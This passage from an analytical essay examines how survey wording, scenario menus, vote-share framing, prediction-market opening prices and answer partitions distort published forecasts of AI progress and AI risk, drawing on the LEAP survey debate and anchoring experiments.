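Within days of the report's release, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, argued that the slow scenario describes artificial general intelligence or something close to it, rather than a plateau, because AI can do much of the work of research assistants, programmers, musicians and customer service staff. Panelists who expected AI to stall had no scenario that described their view. Seeing so much progress labelled "slow" might also have led others to treat it as the least they should expect. If so, the forecasts partly reflect the question writers' own expectations, as far as those show in the options they chose.

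Bouchard later added evidence in a comment on an article about the panel's survey by the blogger titotal, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). At the time, Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot in mid-2032, though their question set more detailed conditions than the slow scenario does. A Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism expected humanoid robots to do household chores around 2035. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000.

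Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, so panelists who expected a stall could still predict votes for "slow". Murphy also defended the panel as a portfolio of questions, some of which cover a wider range. One asks how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with past technologies, on a scale from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. Murphy also noted that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The team had tested versions of the question with a section on current capabilities, but longer surveys make answers worse.

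The "best matching" wording lets someone who expects a stall answer consistently, but the menu can still make a stall seem less likely. The wording also means that the 28% combines votes for the slow scenario as written with votes for anything slower, so it can't show how many panelists expected a plateau.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute that year, disagreed with Bouchard, arguing that panelists would have predicted far more votes for the slow scenario if they had thought it was a very high bar. Bouchard replied that a 95% share for "slow" could equally have been taken as proof that the framing hadn't misled panelists. If both a high and a low share count as evidence against a wording effect, answers to a single version of the question can't test for one.

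Bouchard is right about that, and a split-ballot experiment could settle it. One group would see the existing three scenarios, and the other would see stagnation, the slow scenario and the moderate scenario. If about half the predicted votes still went to the middle option, though it now described a slower world, the choice of scenarios would explain much of the result.

### The slow scenario against the AI of late 2026

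Four years before the deadline, AI has already reached a large part of the slow scenario:

| Slow scenario for the end of 2030 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Literature reviews, but few original solutions to hard problems | AI has gone further in mathematics |
| About half of 8-hour freelance software jobs | Reached or very close |
| Short stories, a song as good as a major label's, travel bookings, office tasks of up to an hour | Mostly reached, depending on who judges and how reliable the work must be |
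| Most customer complaints resolved | Plausible, but it depends on the company and the complaints |
| No car that can drive everywhere a person can | Still true |
| Factory robots for precise, repetitive work | Reached |
| Robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes | Doubtful |

The clearest difference is in research. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the famous open mathematics problems known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040.

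For software, METR's May 2026 result was just over 3 hours, double the 1.5-hour baseline that the Forecasting Research Institute gave when the panel's survey opened on 20 April. The slow scenario requires success on only about half of the 8-hour jobs, an easier standard than METR's 80%. By December, the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that take a person a day or more.

Scores on freelance work in general show a similar jump. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

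Household robots are the weakest match. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But a factory line is much more predictable than a kitchen, and the slow scenario requires robots that can work in at least some real homes.

The low score on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 suggests that Bouchard was right that the AI of 2025 was still far from the slow scenario, and that the panelists who thought AI had already reached it were wrong. But AI then covered most of that distance in little more than a year. The slow scenario has held up far better as a forecast than Bouchard's estimate of less than 1 in 1,000.

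This doesn't show that the menu was fair. Later events can't show whether the options influenced the panelists, because that depends on what they would have answered in 2025 without the options. If the question writer passes a prior on to respondents, the survey measures their own views less well, even if the prior is accurate.

Progress since 2025 has also made the "slow" scenario harder to interpret. If AI stopped improving today, it would exceed that scenario in mathematics but might fall short of it in household robotics. Panelists in 2030 would have to decide how much weight to give each area before choosing the best match.

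### A share of votes or a probability

Bouchard also noticed that panelists had predicted what percentage of people would vote for each scenario rather than giving probabilities. A forecast that a presidential candidate will win 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Working through the problem, titotal distinguished three quantities that the report had mixed up:

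- the probability that progress will be rapid
- the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes
- the share of the panel that will vote for "rapid"

The panelists forecast the rapid scenario's share of the votes. A footnote in the report described their answer as the probability that the scenario would get the most votes, and the main text presented it as the probability that the world would most closely mirror that scenario.

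An example shows how far these can differ. Suppose a panelist sees a 30% chance that 90% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and a 70% chance that only 5% will. Then:

- the expected share is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%
- the median share is 5%, because the lower outcome is the more likely one
- the probability that "rapid" gets the most votes is 30%

The panelist's best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the actual share, answering 30.5% has an expected penalty of about 1,517, compared with 2,168 for 5%. If the penalty is the gap itself, 5% is better, with an expected penalty of 25.5 points compared with 35.7 for 30.5%. According to titotal, the institute uses squared gaps, so 30.5% is the best answer, even though the panelist is certain the actual share will be different.

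The scoring rule also resolves a puzzle that Bouchard raised. Suppose the institute asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Practically all of them will agree, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption might therefore answer 100%, and someone who sees a 49% chance might answer 0%. Those are the best answers if the penalty is the gap between the forecast and the actual share. If the penalty is the square of that gap, the best answers are the probabilities themselves, 51% and 49%.

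A panel-vote question, which resolves by what a later panel says, therefore produces something close to a probability when that panel is nearly unanimous whichever way things turn out and the forecasters aim for the average share.

The panel is unlikely to be unanimous about AI progress. Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *h* the share who would vote "rapid" if it happened, and *l* the share who would do so if it didn't. The expected share is

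*s* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

and solving for the probability gives

*p* = (*s* − *l*) ÷ (*h* − *l*)

The average expert's answer of 23% is compatible with very different probabilities, depending on how the panel would vote:

| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share voting "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
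| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

This treats the average answer as one person's forecast. The probability depends most on how many panelists would call progress rapid when it wasn't. That number could be large, because in 2025 some panelists already thought AI had reached a scenario that Bouchard considered close to general intelligence.

The calculation also assumes that panelists answered the question as written, and some didn't. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, admitted misreading it. The question ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were forecasting. One sentence told them to "select" the scenario that best represented their own views, rather than to predict other people's votes. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure how to interpret the results.

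By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the wording in three places in the report and in its announcement of the results. In the corrected text, 23% is the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not change the numbers or supply the probabilities, which the institute had never asked for.

The institute's Ezra Karger defended panel votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the researchers something to score. He said a vote can also separate a person's own opinion from a forecast. Even if one panelist will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to know how that panelist expects the other experts to vote. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. A forecaster who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may see an even chance of rapid progress, or may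 think the panel votes at random. Karger also objected that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one faulty question did not invalidate the rest.

### Later uses of the same scenarios

The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), run between October 2025 and February 2026, used the same three scenarios but avoided the confusion about vote shares. It asked for the probability that a panel would choose each scenario most often, so the answer for "rapid" in the example above would be 30%. The instructions also reminded respondents to allow for disagreement among the experts.

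On average, economists gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. The lower figures for "rapid" would be expected if some panelists would vote for it even in a slower world, because those votes raise its expected share without making it the winner. But differences in the respondents and dates could also explain the lower figures.

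The survey also gave respondents a starting value by first showing them preliminary results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the average expert expected 29.8% of the panel to choose "slow", 47.9% to choose "moderate" and 22.3% to choose "rapid". The economists' average for the moderate scenario was within half a percentage point of the displayed figure, while their averages for the other two differed by 8 or 9 points. The match may be a coincidence, since a middle option often attracts about half the probability. The survey had no group that answered without seeing the figures, so their effect is unknown.

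The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, also simplifies the result, reporting that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of "materializing". This is a smaller error than the one in the panel's report, because respondents did give a probability. But it was the probability that a panel would choose "rapid" as the closest of three options, which a panel could do even if the world fell well short of the scenario's description.

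Murphy said in November 2025 that the panel's surveys included tests of framing and that the institute would share the results later. The institute's summaries of the two waves from April to June 2026 don't include any such results. The economists' survey can't replace a framing test because it changed the wording, the respondents and the starting values all at once.

The April–May 2026 wave removed the 2030 deadline and asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave lists this question but not the median date. Other forecasts from the same wave suggest that the 23% overstated the chance of a rapid world by 2030. The median expert's forecasts for artificial general intelligence imply about a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) that most of the panel will agree it exists by 2039. The rapid scenario is set nine years earlier, is about as demanding in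 office work, and also requires highly capable household robots. Comparing an average with a median is imprecise, and "best matching" lets somewhat slower worlds count as rapid, but these differences would have to be large to reconcile the two results.

The scenarios now also shape published estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the wave of May and June 2026, panelists forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

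Combining these answers into a single risk estimate requires a probability for each scenario. The predicted vote shares are not those probabilities, and using them as such can distort the estimate. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from "slow" to "rapid" adds 0.8 points to the overall risk (0.1 × (10 − 2)). If the true probability of rapid progress were 4% instead of 23%, and the other 19 points went to "slow", the overall risk would fall by about 1.5 points, a large change for an estimate that must lie between 2% and 10%.

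## Opening prices and answer ranges in prediction markets

Survey organisers can ask people for a forecast without showing them anyone else's. Traders in a prediction market, however, need a price before they can decide whether to buy or sell, so somebody has to choose the first one. Traders who think that price is wrong can profit by correcting it, which is the main reason to expect that it won't matter for long. But the profit from correcting a moderately wrong price can be tiny, and the price may also have influenced what the traders believe.

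### How a market gets its first price

When people trade only with one another, every trade needs a buyer and a seller who disagree. Markets on obscure questions often have too few traders for that, so organisers use an automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009), in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, used a market maker subsidised by the organisers and report that it gave people more reason to trade and eased the shortage of trading partners.

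A widely used formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes a two-week market that used this rule to let participants bet on the results of a social science programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. For each hypothesis, they could buy contracts that paid 100 points if the test result supported it and nothing otherwise. They could see the current market probability on screen.

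Suppose that in a yes/no market a yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and a no contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If the market maker has sold *Y* yes contracts and *N* no contracts, the price of a yes contract is

*p* = *e*^(*Y* ÷ *b*) ÷ (*e*^(*Y* ÷ *b*) + *e*^(*N* ÷ *b*))

The organiser chooses *b*, the liquidity. The larger it is, the more contracts people have to buy to move the price.

Before anyone has traded, *Y* and *N* are both zero, so the price is 50%. An organiser who wants to open at 10% can start the program as if it had already sold about 2.2*b* more no contracts than yes contracts, since ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) is about −2.2. On Manifold, where any user can write a question, yes/no markets have opened either at 50% or at a probability the creator chose.

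### What a trader earns by correcting the price

The market maker charges for each purchase by the change in a running total:

*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*Y* ÷ *b*) + *e*^(*N* ÷ *b*))

Combining this with the price formula gives *C* = *Y* − *b* ln *p*, and also *C* = *N* − *b* ln(1 − *p*).

Now suppose a trader buys no contracts and pushes the price down from *p* to *q*. *Y* stays the same, so by the first expression the purchase costs *b* ln(*p* ÷ *q*). If the event happens, the contracts pay nothing and the trader loses that amount, which is the same as gaining *b* ln(*q* ÷ *p*). If it doesn't happen, the second expression shows that the trader gains *b* ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*)). A trader who believes that the probability is *q* therefore expects to gain

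*b* × [*q* ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))]

A trader who thinks a contract is worth *q* expects to profit most by buying until the price reaches *q*, because each contract bought for less than *q* adds to the expected profit.

For a trader who believes in a 5% chance, the expected gain depends heavily on the opening price:

- From 50%: 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.5) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.5) = −0.115 + 0.610, or 0.495*b*
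- From 10%: 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.1) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.9) = −0.035 + 0.051, or 0.017*b*

The error in the opening price is nine times larger in the first case (45 points against 5), but the reward for correcting it is about 30 times larger. With *b* set at $100, the trader faces these amounts:

| Opening price | Profit if the event doesn't happen | Loss if it does | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
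| 50% | $64.19 | $230.26 | $49.46 |
| 20% | $17.19 | $138.63 | $9.39 |
| 10% | $5.41 | $69.31 | $1.67 |
| 7% | $2.13 | $33.65 | $0.34 |

Few people would research a question and put $69 at risk for an expected profit of $1.67. If traders who believe in a 5% chance want an expected profit of at least $5, they will leave any opening price between about 0.8% and 15% unchanged. So if a market opens at 10% and stays there for a year, the traders may agree with the price, or they may think the chance is 3% and not find the price worth correcting.

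Many estimates of AI risk fall in this range, including the experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament, a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. If a market with the same *b* opened at 3%, a superforecaster who moved it to 0.38% would expect to gain only $1.87, even without the special problems of markets on extinction.

Organisers can raise the reward by raising *b*, but this also raises the most that the market maker can lose. If the market opens at 50%, the maximum loss is *b* ln 2, or about 0.69*b*. If it opens at 10% and the event happens, the market maker can lose 2.3*b*. With *b* at $10,000, a trader who corrected the price from 10% to 5% would earn an expected $167, while the organiser would risk losing about $23,000.

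This explanation for why an opening price persists assumes that traders behave sensibly, without psychological bias. Anchoring would make the price persist even more. Suppose a trader who would otherwise have estimated 5% sees a price of 10% and settles on 7%. The expected profit from moving the price to 7% is only $0.55, so the trader might not bother, and a trader who did would still leave the price 2 points above 5%.

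### Markets on human extinction

In a market on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, traders' money is locked up for decades. The trader who moved the price from 10% to 5% paid $69.31 for contracts that pay $74.72 if humanity survives, a return of 7.8% over 74 years, or about 0.1% a year. The same money in a savings account paying 3% a year would grow to about $618 over that time.

Even someone certain that humanity will survive would often have no reason to trade in a market on human extinction by 2100. At 3% interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2100 is worth about 11 cents today, so buying "No" contracts beats saving only if they cost less than that. Such a person would therefore have no reason to correct any market probability of extinction from 0% to 89%.

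An exchange could compensate traders for tying up their money by investing the stakes and paying interest on them. But nobody could spend the winnings from a "yes" contract on human extinction. A trader who believes the chance of extinction is 5% has reason to keep buying "no" contracts until the "yes" price is close to zero, because "no" contracts pay out in every future in which money is still useful. People might buy "yes" contracts hoping to resell them at a higher price, but then they are betting on what other traders will pay rather than on extinction.

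In a market on human extinction, traders can't collect on a correct bet that it will happen, and all stakes are locked up for decades. Depending on which problem is larger, the price either stays near where the creator set it or falls towards zero, and in neither case does it measure what traders believe. Traders on play-money sites don't give up interest on their stakes, but they do tie up points they could use on questions that resolve sooner. Markets on catastrophes that most people would survive avoid the payout problem but still lock up stakes for decades.

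### Experiments with first prices

Experiments can show whether a first number also changes what traders are willing to pay. Economists in Frankfurt had 216 people trade shares in a laboratory market for ten periods. In each period, a share paid a dividend of 5 or −5 Taler, the experimental currency, with equal chance. The experimenters bought back every share for 50 Taler at the end, so its expected value was 50 Taler throughout.

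The experimenters changed only the chart of recent prices on the traders' screens. For one set of groups, the chart in the first period started at 50 and jumped back there after each trade. Other groups had charts that started at 10 or at 90, and some had no starting point. Nobody had offered to trade at these prices, but the charts had a large effect:

| Start of the chart | Groups | What happened to prices |
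|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | Average gap from the true value of 3% to 5% in every group |
| None | 6 | Gap of 3% to 12% in four groups, 81% and 92% in the other two |
| 90 | 5 | Averaged 87.4 in the first period, then fell slowly towards 50 in four groups |
| 10 | 5 | Started between about 25 and 44 in four groups, rose above 50, then fell back |

With so few groups, chance could explain some of this. The difference in mispricing between a start at 50 and no start had a *p*-value of 0.064. But a first-period average of 87.4 for something worth 50 is a strong pull, and most groups needed several periods to correct the price. They had a strong incentive to do so because the buyback was at most 90 minutes away, whereas traders in a market on AI in 2100 have no such deadline.

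Market prices can also stay close to a first price that the traders set themselves. *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets* reports on a field experiment and a laboratory version of it. In both, the price formed early, reflected participants' initial beliefs, and then stayed fairly constant. The price was significantly wrong even though half of the participants realised it was too high, so a price can stay wrong if too few of the traders who notice the error bet against it.

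An experiment in Amsterdam found that a random starting price had almost no effect on how much people valued a bottle of wine. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, gave 316 people a bottle and had each of them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. The participants said whether they would sell at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls €5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.19).

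Each extra euro on the dice raised the asking price by about 2 cents (95% confidence interval −10 to 14 cents), which is an anchoring index of 0.02 with an upper limit of 0.14. The wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment had an index of about 0.36, but people there were estimating a fact, not pricing something they wanted to keep or sell.

The participants then traded bottles in groups of two or eight, where everyone could see all the bids and offers. The researchers wanted to test whether trading would remove the effect of the dice, but the dice had not affected valuations. Trading did bring valuations closer together. The average gap between a person's asking price and the group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Participants in groups of eight gave less weight to their own earlier valuations than those in pairs did.

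Ioannidis and colleagues think the dice did not influence people's valuations because everyone knew the number was random. They compared earlier experiments in which people had money or goods at stake. The number had no effect on valuations when it was openly random, but a sizeable effect when people could take it as informative. Some researchers had used the last digits of people's social security numbers as an irrelevant starting value, but in one such experiment about a third of participants thought the digits were informative.

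If this is right, a market's opening price should affect traders' beliefs when they think the creator knew something about the question. Most traders probably read an opening price of 50% as an uninformative default. They are more likely to read 10% as the creator's opinion, even when the creator gave it little thought.

Experience may also protect traders. In *Searching for Anchoring Effects in a Naturalistic Environment*, Liu and Johnson (2007) examined bets on 33,304 horses in 2,579 Hong Kong races between 1995 and 2000. If bettors relied too heavily on a horse's last win, horses that had won their last race would win less often than their odds implied. Liu and Johnson tested for this, ran similar tests on information such as the jockey's last result and the horse's past finishing positions, and found that bettors did not anchor on past performance. These bettors had real money at stake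 and learned the result of every race within minutes. Nobody set an opening price in their market, so the study tests only whether bettors rely too heavily on prominent information, not whether an opening price sways them.

### Forecasts shown to forecasters

When a forecasting platform displays its combined forecast, newcomers have good reason to take that number seriously. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2022) reports an experiment close to this situation, in which 549 players of the mobile game Play the Future made about 13,000 predictions on 62 questions about things such as share prices, flight times and the weather. The players did not know that they were in an experiment.

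All players saw one hint, such as Tesla's share price a week earlier ($334.34), and could use a free "key" to unlock a second. Half of those who did saw an accurate but low number (that day's lowest price, $326.00), and the other half saw an accurate but high one (the day's highest, $343.55). Across all the questions, the average anchoring index was 0.61, meaning the gap between the two groups' answers was about 61% of the gap between their hints. The effect was about the same for frequent and occasional players, and players' previous accuracy made no significant difference.

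On 12 questions, Yasseri and Reher replaced the second hint with an invented forecast from a named member of the game's staff. For the closing price of shares in the auction house Sotheby's, "Sally" predicted either $60.31 or $57.81. Players followed these forecasts more closely than factual hints, and their answers varied less. A platform's combined forecast is more like Sally's prediction than last week's share price, though there is much more reason to expect it to be accurate than hers.

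Not all of the 0.61 is error, since yesterday's high and low prices do carry some information. Players who chose to spend a key may also have been the ones who wanted help. But the index shows how much one person's mistake could affect those who come later. Suppose the first forecaster on a platform is 20 percentage points too high, everyone who follows privately holds the correct view, and the platform displays a simple average. Each newcomer moves a fraction *a* of the way from their own view to the displayed number. After *n* forecasts, the error left in the average is roughly proportional to *n*^(*a* − 1):

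| | After 100 forecasts | After 1,900 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers ignore the display (*a* = 0) | 0.2 points | 0.01 points |
| Newcomers follow it as players followed the hints (*a* = 0.61) | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |

The error would shrink faster on a platform that displays the median or gives more weight to recent forecasts, and real forecasters often revise their answers. Metaculus has also hidden its combined forecast for a time after some questions opened. Still, the calculation shows that 1,900 forecasts made by people who can see the combined forecast contain much less independent information than 1,900 made without seeing it.

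### Dividing up the answer range

Markets on dates or quantities usually offer several contracts, each covering part of the range. The question writer decides where to divide the range, and this can influence prices.

With *k* contracts, Hanson's formula starts each of them at 1 ÷ *k* unless the organiser enters other starting quantities. Three date ranges open at 33% each and five open at 20% each, so splitting a range in two doubles its combined opening price relative to each of the others. As with yes/no markets, the reward for correcting these prices can be small. A trader who believes the chances of three ranges are 20%, 30% and 50% expects to gain only 0.069*b* by moving the prices from 33% to match.

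The other way is partition dependence, the pull towards spreading probability evenly across the listed ranges. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, tested whether trading removes it. In their laboratory experiment, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. They divided the possible values into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one trading group and the highest two for another, so each group saw three contracts. Neither group used a market maker, so all prices came from the traders.

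One question was about the temperature in the German city of Münster. The Journalist's Resource's summary of the paper gives the average of the last three trading prices. In one group, the contract for 20 to 23.9°C traded at 0.354 and the contract for 24°C or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. In the other group, a single contract for 20°C or more traded at 0.707. Splitting the same event into two contracts raised its total price by 14 percentage points. Across all questions, the split version was higher by 0.267 for finance, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

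To interpret these numbers, suppose that prices are a mixture of an even spread and what the traders believe:

price = *w* × (1 ÷ *k*) + (1 − *w*) × belief

Traders who knew nothing (*w* = 1) would price each of the three contracts at a third. The two separate contracts would then total 0.667 and the merged one would trade at 0.333, a gap of 0.333. Dividing the actual gaps by 0.333 gives *w* = 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather. By this measure, the finance prices depended more on the number of contracts than on the traders' beliefs. The weather figure may be lowest because people know roughly how warm their own city gets.

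The same bias appeared in a game in which 456 players bet over several weeks on the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. According to Caltech, some players could bet separately on the Miami Heat winning 4–7 or 8–11 playoff games, while others had one contract for 4–11 games. When players stated their own beliefs, the median total probability for split ranges was higher than for merged ones, by 0.20 in basketball and 0.15 in football.

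Sonnemann and colleagues also looked for the bias in 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, where professionals traded. Prices forecast the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities. Racing odds from 6.3 million horse starts between 1992 and 2001 showed a similar pattern. Bettors gave long shots a better chance in small fields than in large ones, as they would if they started from an even split (20% each with five runners, 9% with eleven). Neither data set comes from an experiment, so something other than the bias could explain either pattern. The researchers argue that no single alternative explains all four of their results.

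Traders in the laboratory had no safe way to profit from the bias, because each group saw only one set of contracts. If two real markets divided the same range differently, traders could buy the merged contract on one and bet against the separate ones on the other. In the Münster example, that would earn 14 cents for every dollar of payout, whatever the temperature. On AI questions, two sites often define the event differently, which makes the trade risky because one contract can pay out without the other.

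Evidence from individual judgments is more mixed on the strength of the bias. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found it in five studies and suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated some well-known experiments in a preregistered study of 603 Americans. In these experiments, the wording alone suggests the number of options. For example, "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" suggests two, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven. Most of the results replicated, though with weaker effects than the originals. The experiment in which people chose between a risky option and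 a safer one did not replicate consistently. That experiment is the closest to trading, so the case that partition dependence affects markets rests mainly on the work of Sonnemann and colleagues.

Asking about several ranges in a row can add another bias. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, model an expert's stated probability as a mixture of the underlying belief, partition dependence and two anchors from the expert's earlier answers. Researchers can use such a model in reverse to estimate what the expert believed, but only if they know how large each bias is.

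None of these experiments asked about AI, so applying them to AI markets is an extrapolation. A cautious example uses the smallest weight from the laboratory markets, 0.45. Suppose traders believe that human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, a 30% chance of arriving between 2030 and 2034, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. With those three contracts, the last one trades at 0.45 × 1/3 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 42.5%. If the question writer splits it into 2035–2044, 2045–2059 and 2060 or later (including never), the three new contracts together trade at 0.45 × 3/5 + 0.55 × 0.5, or 54.5%.

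The traders hold the same beliefs in both cases, but the market's median date for human-level AI falls before 2035 in the first and after 2035 in the second. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 divided the possible outcomes in the same way, though the panelists were answering a survey rather than trading. Partition dependence should be weaker among people who know the subject well, but nobody has a long record of being right about when human-level AI will arrive.

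## How much of the published estimates comes from the question

Whether a wording effect is large depends on what it is compared with, such as the gap between two groups of forecasters or the change from one survey to the next. For small probabilities, the most useful measure is the ratio of the higher estimate to the lower one. The public's two medians for extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, differ by a factor of 750,000 but by only about 5 percentage points.

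| Estimates of risk compared | Factor | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Public's median as a percentage and as "1 in X" | 750,000 | Answer format, list of examples, and having answered before |
| 95th and 5th percentile of forecasts in the 2022 tournament, extinction caused by AI | About 370,000 | The individual forecasters |
| Tournament experts and superforecasters, extinction caused by AI | 8 | The group |
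| Mean and median of AI researchers' answers about "future AI advances" | 3 | Only the statistic |
| AI researchers' medians for "inability to control" AI and for "future AI advances" | 2 | One phrase, shown to random groups |
| AI researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied in Europe or North America | 2 | The group |

Changing the form of the question moved the public's median estimate by about as much as the gap between a very worried tournament participant's estimate and a very relaxed one's. Among AI researchers, the wordings that AI Impacts tried made no more difference to estimates than where the researchers had gone to university.

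The simplest way to compare two date forecasts is to count the years between their 50% dates. One of the comparisons below comes from Epoch AI, a research group that analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. They answered a little over a year after the AI researchers in the 2023 survey and saw the same definition of HLMI, but half of them expected it by 2030.

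| Dates compared | Gap in years | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) and all occupations (FAOL), 2023 | 69 | Definition and preceding questions, shown to random groups |
| FAOL in the 2022 and 2023 surveys | 48 | Time and sample |
| HLMI from people asked for probabilities and people asked for years | 17 | Answer format, given to random groups |
| HLMI from AI researchers and from AI Digest's respondents | About 17 | The group, and a little over a year |
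| HLMI in the 2022 and 2023 surveys | 13 | Time and sample |
| HLMI from researchers who studied in Asia and from all others | 11 | The group |

The FAOL curve is so flat that probabilities for the same date are a better comparison than years. For 20 years ahead, the median was 30% for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and 2% for FAOL, which is defined by occupations. That is a 15-fold difference. The two answer formats gave 50% and 30% for HLMI at the same date, a 1.7-fold difference. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore changed the estimate by a larger factor than the eightfold disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extinction.

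Adding up these rows would not show what share of an estimate comes from its wording. The format effect in the public sample may not carry over to AI researchers, and some of the wordings describe different events. The eightfold gap in the tournament is also between groups that answered the same question. If the wording tripled everyone's answer, both medians would be three times too high, but the gap would still be eightfold. Two groups can therefore really disagree even when neither group's estimate is reliable.

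### Measuring disagreement

In their survey on the economic effects of AI, Karger and colleagues measured how much economists disagree and what they disagree about. Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and economic growth mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, the researchers pooled the economists' forecasts. Imagine picking an economist at random, then picking rapid or slower AI progress according to that economist's probabilities, then drawing a growth rate from what the economist expects in that case. The growth rates drawn this way vary for four reasons, and the researchers divided the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) among them. For US GDP growth in 2030, the shares are:

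| Source of variance | One economist's uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| The pace of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty that each economist reports. The economists also disagree far more about how a given amount of AI progress would affect growth than about how much progress there will be, which contradicts Cunningham.

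A rough calculation shows where the 0.3% comes from. The economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and they expect rapid progress to add about 1 point to growth. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore contributes about (0.1 × 1)², or 0.01, to a total variance of 1.494², or 2.23. This is about 0.4% of the total, close to the published share. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add 5 points to growth, the same disagreement would have contributed 25 times as much variance.

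The result depends on the economists' modest growth forecasts, which the survey may have influenced by displaying historical data prominently. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have "over-anchored" to that data. They also note that two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different capabilities. If so, some of the 16.1% would reflect disagreement about AI.

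The method cannot detect a wording effect that shifts everyone's answer by the same amount, because such a shift leaves the variance and all four shares unchanged. AI Impacts assigned its three direct questions about extinction at random, so comparing the answers shows the effect of wording. Answers to the same wording had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, while the averages for the three wordings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Wording therefore explains only about 0.6% of the variance in the answers.

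Question wording explains almost none of the disagreement between researchers, but it is a bigger source of uncertainty in the published average than the size of the sample. The mean of the 1,321 answers about "future AI advances" has a standard error of 23 ÷ √1,321, or 0.6 points. The mean for "inability to control" was 3.2 points higher, five times that error.

### How the question writer's choices reach the published number

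A question writer can influence a published estimate by choosing how to present the event, how to define it, which questions to ask, and which answer to report.

A question can pass on its writer's expectations only if it includes something that reflects them, such as an example, a date or a baseline. Asking for years instead of probabilities moved the HLMI forecast by 17 years, but neither format reflects an opinion about when HLMI will arrive, so the gap came from the question format and not from the writer's expectations.

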